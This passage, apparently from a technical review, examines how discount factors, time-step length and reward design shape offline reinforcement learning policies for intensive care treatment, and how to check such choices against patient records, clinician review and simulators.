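Here γₑ is the evaluation discount factor, γ the guidance discount factor and R the largest reward per step. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be best, and n is the number of recorded examples of each action in each state. The part before the plus sign is the loss from looking less far ahead, and the part after it is the loss from having limited data. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 divides the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 25. But if γₑ is 0.99, it also raises the first part from zero to 80R, and the largest possible return is 100R. The limit is therefore too loose for choosing γ, though it explains why the best γ rises as data accumulate.

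Jiang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in small, randomly generated models with an evaluation value of 0.99. A higher γ always looked better when they scored policies in the model estimated from the data, but when they scored the same policies in the true model, performance first improved as γ rose and then got worse. A designer who scores policies in the model used to train them will therefore miss the harm from setting γ too high.

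*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to learning from fixed records. Its main tests used simulated robots, not patients. In one set of tests, each program learned from 50 runs of medium quality plus up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table shows scores for batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which avoids actions that are rare in the records.

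| Robot | Random fragments | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at the lower γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0 | 59.6 | 51.5 (γ = 0.95) |
| Walker | 100 | 18.6 | 52.1 (γ = 0.95) |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.8 | 40.3 (γ = 0.90) |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.0 | 41.6 (γ = 0.90) |
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 40.2 | 42.1 (γ = 0.95) |
| Half-cheetah | 100 | 35.4 | 36.4 (γ = 0.95) |

For two of the three robots, a lower γ made learning succeed on poor data where it otherwise failed, but lowered scores by 8 to 13 points when the data were clean. Each score averages only three training runs, but the larger differences far exceed the variation between runs. Hu and colleagues also found that the best γ is higher when the dataset is larger and when other safeguards against rare actions are stronger.

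A lower γ is less attractive in clinical models than in these robot tasks. Many sepsis models have at most about 20 steps and give a single reward at the end. Over 18 steps, errors of size e at each step can add up to 16.5e at γ = 0.99. Lowering γ to 0.95 reduces that total by about a quarter, to 12.1e, but it cuts the weight of a reward 18 steps ahead by more than half, from 83% to 40%. The analysis by Hu and colleagues also favours a higher γ when rewards are sparse. In mazes where a simulated robot earned a reward only at the goal, it scored higher at γ = 0.98 than at γ = 0.99 in the largest maze (45.7 against 37.8), but about the same in the smallest (86.7 and 87.4).

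Hu and colleagues describe a second benefit of lowering γ, which they call pessimism. They prove that learning with a lower γ is equivalent to planning for the worst case among models in which, with some probability at each step, the system jumps to an arbitrary state whatever the action. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to a probability of about 4%. They note that this caution is coarse because it applies equally to every action, whether doctors gave a dose thousands of times or five times.

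The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that the process never ends. In a model of a hospital stay, discounting is equivalent to adding a 1 − γ chance at each step that the stay ends with no further reward. If survival earns 100 and death 0, ending this way earns the same as death, so a lower γ does make the program pessimistic. A lower γ makes it optimistic if death earns −100 and survival 0, because ending this way then earns the same as survival.

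### What 0.99 means in hours

A discount factor has no clinical meaning until the designer states the time step. The table converts γ = 0.99 into clock time.

| Time step | Length of 100 steps | Reward loses half its weight after | Weight left after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8.3 hours | 5.7 hours | 0.02% |
| 1 hour | 4.2 days | 2.9 days | 48.5% |
| 4 hours | 16.7 days | 11.5 days | 83.5% |
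| 1 day | 100 days | 69 days | 97.0% |

To keep the same attitude to the future after changing the time step, the designer has to convert γ:

new γ = old γ^(new step / old step)

A γ of 0.99 per four hours equals 0.99^(1/4), or 0.9975, per hour. A γ of 0.99 per hour equals 0.99⁴, or 0.961, per four hours.

CN-PR and *IntelliLung* both use γ = 0.99, but CN-PR uses four-hour steps and *IntelliLung* uses one-hour steps. A reward therefore loses 6% of its weight for each day of delay in CN-PR and 21% in *IntelliLung*. CN-PR's records last at most 72 hours, so discounting never removes more than about a sixth of a reward. The average ventilation episode in *IntelliLung* lasts about 100 hours, so a reward at the end keeps only 37% of its weight when discounted back to the start. With γ = 0.9975, which gives about the same daily discount as in CN-PR, it would keep 78%.

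This partly explains why Yousuf and colleagues had difficulty with an end-of-episode reward for ventilator-free days. They were reluctant to raise γ, citing Hu and colleagues, and that is reasonable, but 0.9975 per hour discounts future rewards at least as steeply over the same period as the value that sepsis researchers routinely use with four-hour steps.

Rewards given at every step also need converting when the step length changes. If a patient earns 1 point for each four-hour step with blood pressure in range, a model with one-hour steps should give about 0.25 points per step. Otherwise, the patient earns four times as much over the same four hours, and blood pressure gets more weight relative to survival than the designer intended.

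### Four step sizes compared

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same patients. Most earlier sepsis studies had followed the AI Clinician in using four-hour steps, although Lu and colleagues had found that one-hour steps substantially changed the learned policy. Sun and Tang used 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, 5.9% of which ended in death. Each record covers up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis and up to 52 hours after it.

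The actions were the AI Clinician's grid of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, with fluid volumes scaled to the length of the step. The top fluid level started at 500 ml for a one-hour step and 2 litres for a four-hour step. For each step size, a neural network summarised the patient's history, a second model estimated how often doctors chose each dose, and BCQ learned the policy. The reward was +100 for survival and 0 for death. The discount factor γ was 0.99 for learning and 1 for evaluation.

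With this reward and γ = 1, a policy's value is the percentage of patients who survive. The doctors' policy scored 94.09, which matches the recorded mortality. A designer can therefore read the learned policies' scores as survival rates and compare them without correcting for the length of each patient's record.

A policy that acts every hour and one that acts every eight hours would normally need different test datasets. Sun and Tang instead tested every policy at all four step sizes. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its dose level for four steps. To test a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they assumed its first dose continued for four hours, then converted the total into a four-hour dose level. The table shows estimated survival for policies trained with a fixed, nearest-neighbour estimate of doctors' choices.

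| Step used in training | 1-hour test data | 2-hour test data | 4-hour test data | 8-hour test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and performed best overall. Only the two-hour policy matched or exceeded the doctors' score on all four test sets. The highest score, 97.6 for the four-hour policy, comes from an effective sample of about 26 patients, which is below the team's cut-off.

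The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. On one-hour data, the 95% interval is 94.1 to 98.0 for the two-hour policy and 91.6 to 96.4 for the eight-hour policy. Even the two-hour estimate is based on an effective sample of about 47 patients from a test set of roughly 2,750. The trend also changed when a neural network, trained alongside the policy, estimated the doctors' choices. The eight-hour policy then scored higher than the one-hour policy on all four test sets, though on three of them its effective sample was fewer than 20 patients. Sun and Tang set their sample-size cut-offs by hand and acknowledge that this could bias the results.

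The paper's comparison of step sizes also changes the discounting. It gives a single discount factor of 0.99 for learning and mentions no rescaling, so a policy with shorter steps discounts future rewards faster in clock time.

| Time step | Steps in 80 hours | Weight of a reward 80 hours ahead at γ = 0.99 | γ equivalent to 0.99 per 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 45% | 0.9975 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 67% | 0.9950 |
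| 4 hours | 20 | 82% | 0.9900 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 90% | 0.9801 |

The reward for survival comes at discharge or at the end of the record, so faster discounting favours an early discharge. With one-hour steps, a 57% chance of survival with discharge after 24 hours has the same value in training as certain survival with discharge after 80 hours. With eight-hour steps, the equivalent chance is 93%. Evaluating at γ = 1 removes this distortion from the scores, but the policies were still trained with it. The advantage of shorter steps could come from finer measurements, stronger discounting or chance. Repeating the experiment with the values in the last column would separate the first two explanations.

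### How discounting rewards delay

If the reward for death is −100 and γ is 0.99, a death five steps ahead counts as −95 and a death 20 steps ahead as −82. A treatment that delays death from step 5 to step 20 therefore gains 13 points, although the patient dies either way. With four-hour steps, the delay is 60 hours, which some families would value and others would see as more time on a ventilator. A designer who chooses −100 and 0.99 has assigned those hours a positive value, probably without intending to.

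With rewards of 0 for death and +100 for survival, the program gains nothing by delaying a death, but it gains by ending successful courses sooner because the discounted reward for survival is 95 after 5 steps and 82 after 20. Rewards of ±100 encourage it both to delay deaths and to end successful courses sooner. In an invented example, survivors of two treatments all leave after 10 steps. Under treatment A, 80% of patients survive and the others die after 5 steps. Under treatment B, 79% survive and the others die after 20 steps.

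| Reward for survival and death | A at γ = 0.99 | B at γ = 0.99 | A at γ = 1 | B at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 and 0 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 80 | 79 |
| 0 and −100 | −19.0 | −17.2 | −20 | −21 |
| +100 and −100 | 53.3 | 54.3 | 60 | 58 |

At γ = 1, treatment A, which saves one more patient per 100, scores higher than B under all three rewards. At γ = 0.99, B scores higher under both rewards that penalise death, because the patients who die under B die later. In general, these rewards are guaranteed to rank treatments in the same order only at γ = 1, where the timing of an outcome has no effect.

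The discount may depend on the length of the patient's record rather than the time of death. In the AI Clinician, the penalty for death comes at the end of the intensive care record, whenever the patient dies. If a patient leaves intensive care after 12 hours and dies on day 60, the discounted penalty is about −98. If another patient dies in intensive care after 72 hours, it is about −84. The later death has the larger penalty because that patient's record is shorter.

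Discounting can place an even larger hidden value on early discharge. Suppose that survival earns +100 at discharge, death earns 0, and a treatment gives an 80% chance of survival. With one-hour steps at γ = 0.99, discharge one day sooner is worth as much as 17 percentage points of survival. With four-hour steps, it is worth about 5. A physician who would give up only half a percentage point of survival for a day would need a γ of about 0.9997 per hour. Setting γ to 1 and subtracting a separate amount for each day is clearer, because physicians can then see the value placed on a day and change it without also changing the value placed on delaying a death.

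### Values that read as probabilities

Milani Fard and Pineau note that γ can be 1 when the number of steps is limited, but must be below 1 when it is unlimited, to keep the return finite. The return also stays finite without discounting if every course of treatment ends and the only reward comes at the end. If the reward is −1 for death and 0 for everything else, and γ is 1, the Q-value of a treatment is minus the probability of death after choosing it and then following the policy, so a Q-value of −0.3 means a 30% risk. With γ at 0.99, a Q-value of −0.83 could mean either an 83% risk of immediate death or certain death 18 steps later.

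The undiscounted scale suits a search for medical dead-ends, which *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines as states from which a patient will die whatever treatments follow. Every action in such a state has a Q-value of −1 on this scale. Fatemi and colleagues aim to avoid each treatment in proportion to its chance of leading to a dead-end, rather than to find the single best treatment. They trained neural networks to discover and confirm dead-ends in the records of patients with sepsis. They report finding dead-ends, as well as differences between the treatments that are secure under their rule and those that patients received.

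It's impossible to prove from records that no treatment would have worked. If doctors withdrew treatment from every patient in some state, that state will look like a dead end even if some of those patients could have survived. Doctors should therefore treat a dead-end label as a reason to review earlier decisions, never as a reason to stop care.

*Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) replaces the fixed discount with the estimated probability of surviving the next step, given the patient's state and treatment. The reward is 1 for release and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities over three steps are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99 and the patient is then released, the value at the start is their product, 0.92. An hour in shock lowers the value more than an hour of stable recovery because the patient is less likely to survive it. Errors in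 the estimated survival probabilities carry over into the values.

Setting γ to 1 is risky because some models let a patient cycle through the same states indefinitely. If death earns −1 and survival 0, a policy that keeps the patient cycling forever scores 0, the same as recovery. If survival earns +1 and death 0, that policy still scores 0, but this is now the lowest possible score. Rewarding survival is therefore safer at γ = 1, and the designer should also check that every patient's trajectory ends.

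### Discounting health over years

In chronic disease, treatments have costs and benefits decades apart, so discounting expresses a real preference about time. Economists usually state the discount as a yearly rate r, which corresponds to γ = 1/(1 + r) per year. Official bodies recommend different rates. The 2022 methods manual of NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, sets 3.5% for both costs and health but allows 1.5% in some cases where benefits last for decades. An American expert panel recommended 3% in 2016, Canada's 2017 guidelines set 1.5%, and Australia's 2016 guidelines for drug funding set 5%. These rates change, so a designer should check the current edition.

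The choice of discount rate can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a preventive drug's side effects take 0.01 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) from a patient at the start of each year for 20 years, and the drug then prevents a loss of 0.3 QALYs.

| Yearly rate | γ per year | Weight of health in 20 years | Net benefit in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | +0.100 |
| 1.5% | 0.985 | 74% | +0.048 |
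| 3% | 0.971 | 55% | +0.013 |
| 3.5% | 0.966 | 50% | +0.004 |
| 5% | 0.952 | 38% | −0.018 |

The drug is worth taking at a discount rate of 3.5% but not at 5%. A designer should therefore use the rate set by the health system that will adopt the policy, and also test other rates. The rate should not include the patient's risk of dying before she benefits, because the transition probabilities already account for it.

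The usual discounting in intensive care is steep compared with these rates. At 3.5% a year, health 72 hours from now keeps 99.97% of its weight, and γ is 0.99998 per four-hour step. A γ of 0.99 per four-hour step would give health one year from now less than a billionth of the weight of health today. Nobody values patients' lives that way, so the only defensible reasons for using 0.99 in a short intensive care model are statistical or computational.

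### Choosing and checking a value

1. Ask physicians how long after a decision its effects still matter, and whether an earlier result is better in itself. If only the final outcome matters and every course ends, the evaluation value is 1. If time on a machine matters, give it a separate term in the reward.
2. If physicians do want later results to count less, ask for a weight at a date and convert it to the time step. Suppose a result after 28 days should keep 90% of its weight. The value is 0.9^(1/168), or 0.9994, for four-hour steps and 0.9^(1/672), or 0.9998, for one-hour steps.
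3. Calculate the returns of an early death, a late death, an early discharge and a late discharge. If physicians disagree with the order or the size of the gaps, change the reward or γ before training.
4. Use a lower value for learning only for a stated statistical reason, such as few examples of important treatments or unstable Q-values. Don't let the program choose γ by minimising its own prediction error, because a lower γ makes the target easier to predict. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a method of this kind settled at 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three simulated tasks.
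5. Train with several learning values and evaluate every policy at the value from step 1 or 2, on patients whose records played no part in training. Because the reward and the evaluation value stay fixed, the designer can compare the estimated returns directly.
6. Report both values with the time step, for example "0.99 per four hours for learning, 1 for evaluation". If the step size changes, convert the values and the rewards for each step before comparing results.

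## Checking the choice against past records

After fixing a reward function and a discount factor, a designer can train a policy and examine its recommendations. Past records can expose several kinds of mistake before the policy reaches a patient, though they can't prove that the choice was right. The checks below start with those that take the least effort, so that physicians don't spend time on a reward that a computer could have ruled out.

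| Order | Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train under several defensible rewards, several times each, and compare the advice | Advice that depends on an arbitrary weight or on chance |
| 2 | Score policies that nobody would use, such as random doses | An evaluation that can't tell good treatment from bad |
| 3 | Calculate how many recorded patients each estimate rests on | Rewards that lead to treatments the records can't judge |
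| 4 | Have clinicians read simulated courses beside the patients' charts | Implausible predictions, missing information and wrong goals |
| 5 | Run the policy in a simulator, if the disease has one | Harm that follows from known physiology |

### Vary the reward and compare the advice

In 2020, Lu and colleagues compared several rewards on 7,956 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, to choose among the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every hour. Like Peng and colleagues, they gave a short-term reward for a fall in the predicted log-odds of death. Their long-term rewards combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, and a constant C set the weight of survival time.

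Estimates of a policy's value vary a great deal, so the team instead counted how often each policy recommended each combination across all the patient-hours in the test set. A designer can compare any two rewards this way, whatever their units. Every long-term reward led to high fluid doses more often than the short-term reward did, and at C = 100 the policy recommended the largest dose level 40% of the time. Doctors can't have used that level in more than about a quarter of the hours, because it covers only the top quarter of the doses they gave.

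Lu and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points. The recommended treatments varied much more between these runs under the long-term rewards, although the policies' estimated values were similar. Training had produced several quite different ways to treat sepsis, and the estimates could not show which was better.

The team changed more than the reward in this experiment. They stopped training after 15,000 steps instead of the usual 100,000, and for the long-term rewards they picked the best restart by its own Q-values instead of an off-policy estimate. Settings unrelated to the reward also had large effects. When the patient's state left out earlier doses, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every hour. With four-hour steps, it recommended vasopressors 40% more often than with one-hour steps. Fixing such faults should come before comparing rewards,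 since missing information in the state can by itself make a reward look bad.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the algorithm had no safeguard against doses that were rare in the records. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, it recommended vasopressors five to seven times as often as physicians gave them. Later studies often use conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the training loss at each recorded step:

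penalty = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded action)

The sum runs over all available actions. Suppose the recorded dose has a Q-value of 3 and the network assigns 5 to a dose that doctors never chose. The penalty is then 2.1. If training lowers the second value to 1, the penalty falls to 0.1. A rare dose can therefore keep a high Q-value only if the evidence for it in the records is strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

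The choice of reward still matters with conservative Q-learning. Tan and colleagues used this safeguard with the same network and settings for all four of their rewards. Departures from the CN-PR policy were associated with far more extra fluid than departures from the survival-only policy, so the two policies evidently recommend different doses.

Rhee also used conservative Q-learning, and varied the two parts of the stroke reward separately. Subtracting predicted prognosis from both parts lowered the estimated gain over physicians from +0.0101 to +0.0025. Subtracting it only from the final disability score lowered the gain by more than twice as much, to an implied value of about −0.0065. The two corrections therefore had opposite effects on the estimate, which would not have been visible from comparing only the original and final rewards. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also remove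 about a quarter of any true treatment effect, but that is too little to explain the drop. With disability at one year as the outcome, the gain fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

When policies disagree, Lu and colleagues suggest finding situations where the policies all give the same advice and having specialists and epidemiologists examine that advice separately. This is a sensible way to get something useful from an unstable result. But the shared advice can still be wrong, because all of the policies were learned from the same records and share any confounding in them.

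### Score policies that nobody would use

A program's own estimate of its policy's value is poor evidence of how good the policy is. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation, in which a separate network learns the value of a fixed policy. Independent methods can also fail, so a designer can test them on obviously bad policies.

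In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of check on the AI Clinician's sepsis task, with death in hospital as the outcome. They compared ten policies: several from offline learning algorithms, one from a network trained to imitate doctors, and four naive policies, including random doses, no drugs and maximum doses. They made 17,550 evaluations across three rewards, nine evaluation measures and 13 patient groups.

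The algorithms' performance changed considerably with the reward and the evaluation measure, and in some combinations random dosing beat the learned policies. Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers need standard evaluation methods and should always compare against naive policies. Their count of "wins" exaggerates the instability somewhat, because a tiny lead counts as much as a large one and the patient groups overlap. Still, a study that reports one reward and one evaluation method could have reached a different conclusion with another pair that looked equally reasonable.

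If random dosing scores higher than the doctors' dosing, either the evaluation or the reward may be at fault. A designer can find out which by keeping the reward and changing the evaluation method, then calculating a few returns by hand. One of the three rewards in Luo and colleagues' study has a flaw that a hand calculation reveals. At each step it subtracts the patient's NEWS2 score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it subtracts a further 1 if the patient dies. Death therefore adds only the same penalty as one step at the worst possible score, although Luo and colleagues write that the scaling removes the need to tune weights. Without discounting, a patient who averages 0.8 over two steps and dies scores −2.6, which is higher than the −5.4 for a patient who averages 0.3 over 18 steps and survives. A policy could score well under this reward by shortening lives, and no evaluation method would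 correct that.

Xu and colleagues scored their policies on the same reward, written by a language model, and the policy trained on mortality alone came last in sepsis and ventilation. They take this as evidence that rewarding stable physiology gives a more reliable signal, but the ranking may simply reflect the reward used for scoring.

### Rule out rewards that the records cannot judge

When importance sampling gives a few patients most of the weight, the estimate rests on little evidence. The *effective sample size* expresses how many equally weighted patients would carry about the same information:

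N_eff = (Σρ)² / Σρ²

Here ρ is a patient's weight, and both sums run over all patients. If 100 patients each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 100. If one patient has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is 3.9, and the estimate depends mostly on that one patient's outcome.

In Rhee's stroke study, the effective sample size was 0.21%, which would be about 94 patients if it applied to all 44,894. Rhee therefore rejected importance sampling and relied on fitted Q-evaluation. That method returns an estimate even when few patients were treated as the policy recommends, because its network extrapolates from the other patients, so a small effective sample is a reason for caution about both methods.

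The reward affects this number through the policy it produces. If the policy recommends unfamiliar treatment, the records contain few patients by which to judge it. A designer can check this before looking at any estimated return. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019; final version 2020) turns this idea into a test that a reward must pass.

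1. Write the reward as a weighted sum of a few terms, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to 1. Train a policy on the designer's first proposal.
2. Estimate from the records, by importance sampling, the discounted total of each term that the policy would collect.
3. Check that the policy stays near past practice. If the doctors' return under this reward is V, the policy's return must lie between V / (1 + ε) and V / (1 − ε). With V = 10 and ε = 0.5, that means between 6.7 and 20.
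4. Check that the estimate is precise enough. A statistical lower bound on the return must be at least 1 − Δ times the estimate. With an estimate of 12 and Δ = 0.5, the bound must be at least 6.
5. If the reward fails, search for the closest weights that pass. The program trains policies on slightly altered weights, uses each failure to exclude a region of possible weights, and averages the results over many rounds.

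Step 3 also rejects rewards under which the policy appears to do far better than doctors. Prasad and colleagues reason that a large departure from practice is more often due to the designer forgetting something than to doctors being badly wrong.

They applied the method to 6,883 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III in which patients were successfully discharged from hospital after ventilation. Each hour, the policy decides whether the patient should be on the ventilator. The reward has three penalties: for ventilation beyond 48 hours, for going back on the ventilator, and for abnormal measurements while off it. The table lists the weights in that order.

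| Penalties in the first proposal | Effective sample size before the search | Effective sample size after it | Weights after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Return to the ventilator only | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
| Abnormal measurements only | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

The search raised the effective sample size every time. The first row is the clearest warning. The test set contained 3,883 admissions, but the estimate for a reward that only penalises long ventilation has an effective sample size of two patients, and even the corrected version has one of 13.

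A physician reviewing the corrected rewards would reject two of them because a negative weight turns a penalty into a bonus. The reward in the second row gives a small bonus for long ventilation, and the one in the third gives a small bonus for putting the patient back on the ventilator. A designer can prevent this by fixing the sign of each weight before the search.

The accepted weights cluster around a heavy penalty for abnormal measurements off the ventilator, which favours late removal. Prasad and colleagues write that this may reveal a bias in doctors' behaviour. The method therefore steers designers who want shorter ventilation back towards the habit they hoped to change. For this reason, the effective sample size is better used only to rule out rewards. A low value can show that the records contain too little evidence to evaluate a reward, but a high value may mean only that the policy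 copies the doctors.

Three details are worth checking before reusing the method. The team set ε and Δ at 0.9 for the ventilator task, so a policy scoring almost ten times as high as the doctors would still pass. The range in step 3 assumes positive returns. If the doctors' return is −10, the lower limit is −5.3 and the upper limit is −100, so no policy can satisfy both. The discount factor was 0.9 per hour, so a penalty 48 hours ahead keeps less than 1% of its weight.

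### Read simulated courses beside the chart

A reward can pass all these checks and still lead to advice that a doctor would recognise as absurd. Ji and colleagues developed trajectory inspection to find such advice. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with 20,090 admissions and used its estimated transition probabilities to simulate patients. Starting from a chosen state, the computer repeatedly draws a treatment from the learned policy and a next state from the model until the simulated patient dies, leaves or reaches 20 steps. A clinician reads several simulated courses alongside the real patient's measurements and notes.

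Reading random cases would take too long, so the team picked cases in two ways. They looked for surprisingly aggressive treatment, meaning states in which doctors had chosen the recommended dose at most 1% of the time, and found 15 such states. They also looked for surprisingly good outcomes. For each starting state, they compared the average reward of five simulated courses with what had happened to the real patients, and examined the states with the largest gaps.

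The patient chosen for aggressive treatment had come to intensive care after coronary bypass surgery. Her doctors gave her fluid and vasopressors soon after the operation, then reduced or stopped both. Within a day she was awake and breathing without the ventilator, and by the next day her doctors were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. She went home five days after surgery.

The simulated courses began 20 hours into her stay, when she was already recovering. The policy restarted both fluid and vasopressors at substantial doses, which could have filled her lungs with fluid. In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. The drug also barely changed her simulated blood pressure at the next step, although real vasopressors work within half an hour.

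This advice came from a small sample. Only six patients in her state had received the recommended dose, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the doctors' usual dose, 148 survived and 13 died. Samples were also small in other states. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended action, the records contained an average of 6.4 examples of it. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but in 87 the policy recommended one.

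The patient chosen for a surprisingly good outcome was a man who had collapsed. Scans showed fluid around his right lung and a large mass, which turned out to be advanced lung cancer. Draining the fluid helped, and his doctors began to reduce the vasopressors after 44 hours. Twelve days after the recorded course ended, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon after moving to comfort care. He was alive at 90 days in all five simulated courses, two of which ended after only four hours.

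The missing cancer diagnosis is a better explanation than the choice of reward. Without the diagnosis, the model predicted his future from patients who had similar measurements but a curable illness, and a different reward would not have supplied it. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reward may have been wrong for him, because it was based on survival when his doctors may already have been aiming for comfort. The dates make this doubtful, since his doctors were still treating him actively during the period the model covered.

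### Final rewards on records that stop early

Two strange cases don't establish a general fault, especially when the search was designed to find them. Ji and colleagues therefore counted how often simulated survivors left intensive care while still on a vasopressor, something doctors normally avoid.

| Courses ending in survival | On a vasopressor at the end | On a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Training records that end in discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
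| Training records cut off at 20 steps | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated courses under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Part of the cause is how long stays are recorded. The records stop after 20 four-hour steps, even if the patient is still in intensive care. The AI Clinician's method then adds an artificial last step that ends in survival or death, depending on whether the patient was alive at 90 days, and assigns the final reward to that step.

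In an invented example, doctors gave a high vasopressor dose 20 times to patients in one state. In 15 cases, the patient was in another state four hours later. In the other five, the record reached its limit, and four of those patients were alive at 90 days. None of the 20 left intensive care, but the model estimates that 25% of patients who receive this dose leave within four hours, most of them alive. The dose therefore has an immediate expected reward of 0.20 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 15.

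The state does not record how much time has passed, so the model applies the same chance to a patient who has just arrived. It also gives her the prospects of people who had already survived more than three days. Maximising reward then favours treatments that were common at the cut-off.

Ji and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating the doctors' own policy. The lengths of the simulated stays should have matched the training records, but far too many were short. At the steps before the cut-off, the model systematically overestimated the chance that a stay would end. Komorowski and colleagues had compared average lengths when they defended the model, but an average can hide this error because the extra early endings offset the missing cluster of records at step 20.

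The cut-off can't explain the whole difference, since only 10.3% of the surviving patients with cut-off records were on a vasopressor. The learned policy also prescribes more vasopressors than doctors do. Four-hour steps add to the difference because the model records the highest dose in each step. A patient who stopped the drug in the first hour and left in the fourth appears to have left while receiving it.

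Following each stay to its real end is a better remedy than adding a penalty for leaving while on a vasopressor, which would keep the false discharges in the data. If that isn't possible, the program can value the last recorded state by its estimated Q-value, as it does at every other step, and apply the final reward only when a patient really left or died. Adding the elapsed time to the state would at least stop the model from spreading the artificial endings over the whole stay.

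### Simulators as partial tests

In a simulator, researchers can run a policy and measure its effects directly instead of inferring them from past decisions. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates invented long-term diseases. Each patient has a hidden disease state, and the policy receives only symptoms, which overlap between states. It chooses among 16 treatments until the patient goes into remission or the time runs out. The reward combines remission, symptoms and the cost of treatment.

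Hargrave and colleagues simulated eight diseases and generated 131,072 patient courses for each, as if from a trial that repeatedly randomises treatment. Conservative Q-learning performed best and beat a simulated standard of care. Results were worse with realistic amounts of data. The first algorithm to beat the standard of care needed 2,048 patients, and the largest real trial of this design had 2,876.

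Scores also depended on the source of the training data. In one of the diseases, conservative Q-learning scored 79.4 when trained on randomised treatments and 54.3 when trained on simulated doctors' decisions. An ordinary deep Q-network scored 77.0 and −59.6 on the same two datasets. Hospital records resemble the simulated doctors' decisions more than the randomised treatments, so they are a hard test for any reward function.

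Because the simulator gives the true return, Hargrave and colleagues could also check the accuracy of off-policy evaluation. For policies that imitated past treatment, the typical error was between 2.3 and 12.3 points, depending on the evaluation method. For policies trained with conservative Q-learning, it was between 10.7 and 106.4 points, even with 131,072 test patients. The methods were least reliable for the policies that differed most from past treatment, and those are the policies a designer most needs to evaluate.

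*EpiCare* also counts adverse events separately from the reward. The deep Q-network earned more reward than implicit Q-learning but caused more adverse events. A designer testing several rewards should therefore compare adverse events as well as returns. Hargrave and colleagues used only one reward, so their results concern algorithms and evaluation methods, but the same set-up could be used to compare rewards in this way.

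A simulator built for a particular organ can test more specific claims. Yu and colleagues ran their ventilator policies on 98 "digital twins", simulated patients based on equations for air flow, gas exchange and circulation. They drew each twin's lung stiffness, airway resistance and starting blood gases from ranges calibrated on patients in Aachen. A policy passed if it kept oxygen pressure at or above 60 mmHg, carbon dioxide pressure at or below 60 mmHg and peak airway pressure at or below 35 cmH₂O. The table shows the whole numbers of patients that match the published percentages.

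| Policy | Return estimated from records | Twins within limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 47 of 98 |
| Kondrup and colleagues' method | 0.79 | 34 of 98 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41 of 98 |
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43 of 98 |

The two tests rank the policies in opposite orders, except for the new method. Yu and colleagues attribute this to off-policy evaluation, but the tests also use different measures. The estimated return includes survival and a severity score, while the twin test uses blood gases and airway pressure, so the disagreement could come from the reward as much as from the evaluation. The new method's advantage over clinicians is also only four twins.

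Tests on digital twins can refute a reward for lower driving pressure quite quickly. If the policy lowers the pressure and carbon dioxide rises to a dangerous level, the rise will appear within a few simulated hours, and past doctors' choices won't confound the result. Here, 44 of the 98 twins had a lower driving pressure under the new policy, and Yu and colleagues report that nearly all the twins that met the gas targets were among those 44. This supports the reward, but only within the physiology that the equations include.

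A simulator should also reproduce the results doctors already get. The clinicians' policy kept fewer than half of the twins within limits. The twins may represent unusually difficult patients, or the policy, estimated from American records, may transfer badly to patients modelled on German records. Until someone finds out which, a pass or a failure is hard to interpret.

Training and testing in the same simulator makes success even easier. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* generates its training records from simulated patients, then runs the learned policies in the same simulators. This is a fair test of a learning algorithm, but any error in the simulated physiology affects both training and testing, so it goes unnoticed. Hargrave and colleagues warn against treating their invented diseases as models of real ones. Yu and colleagues' twins are closer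 to real patients, but they have no 90-day outcome, so the reward of ±1 for survival remains untested.

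## Testing the choice in patients and recording it

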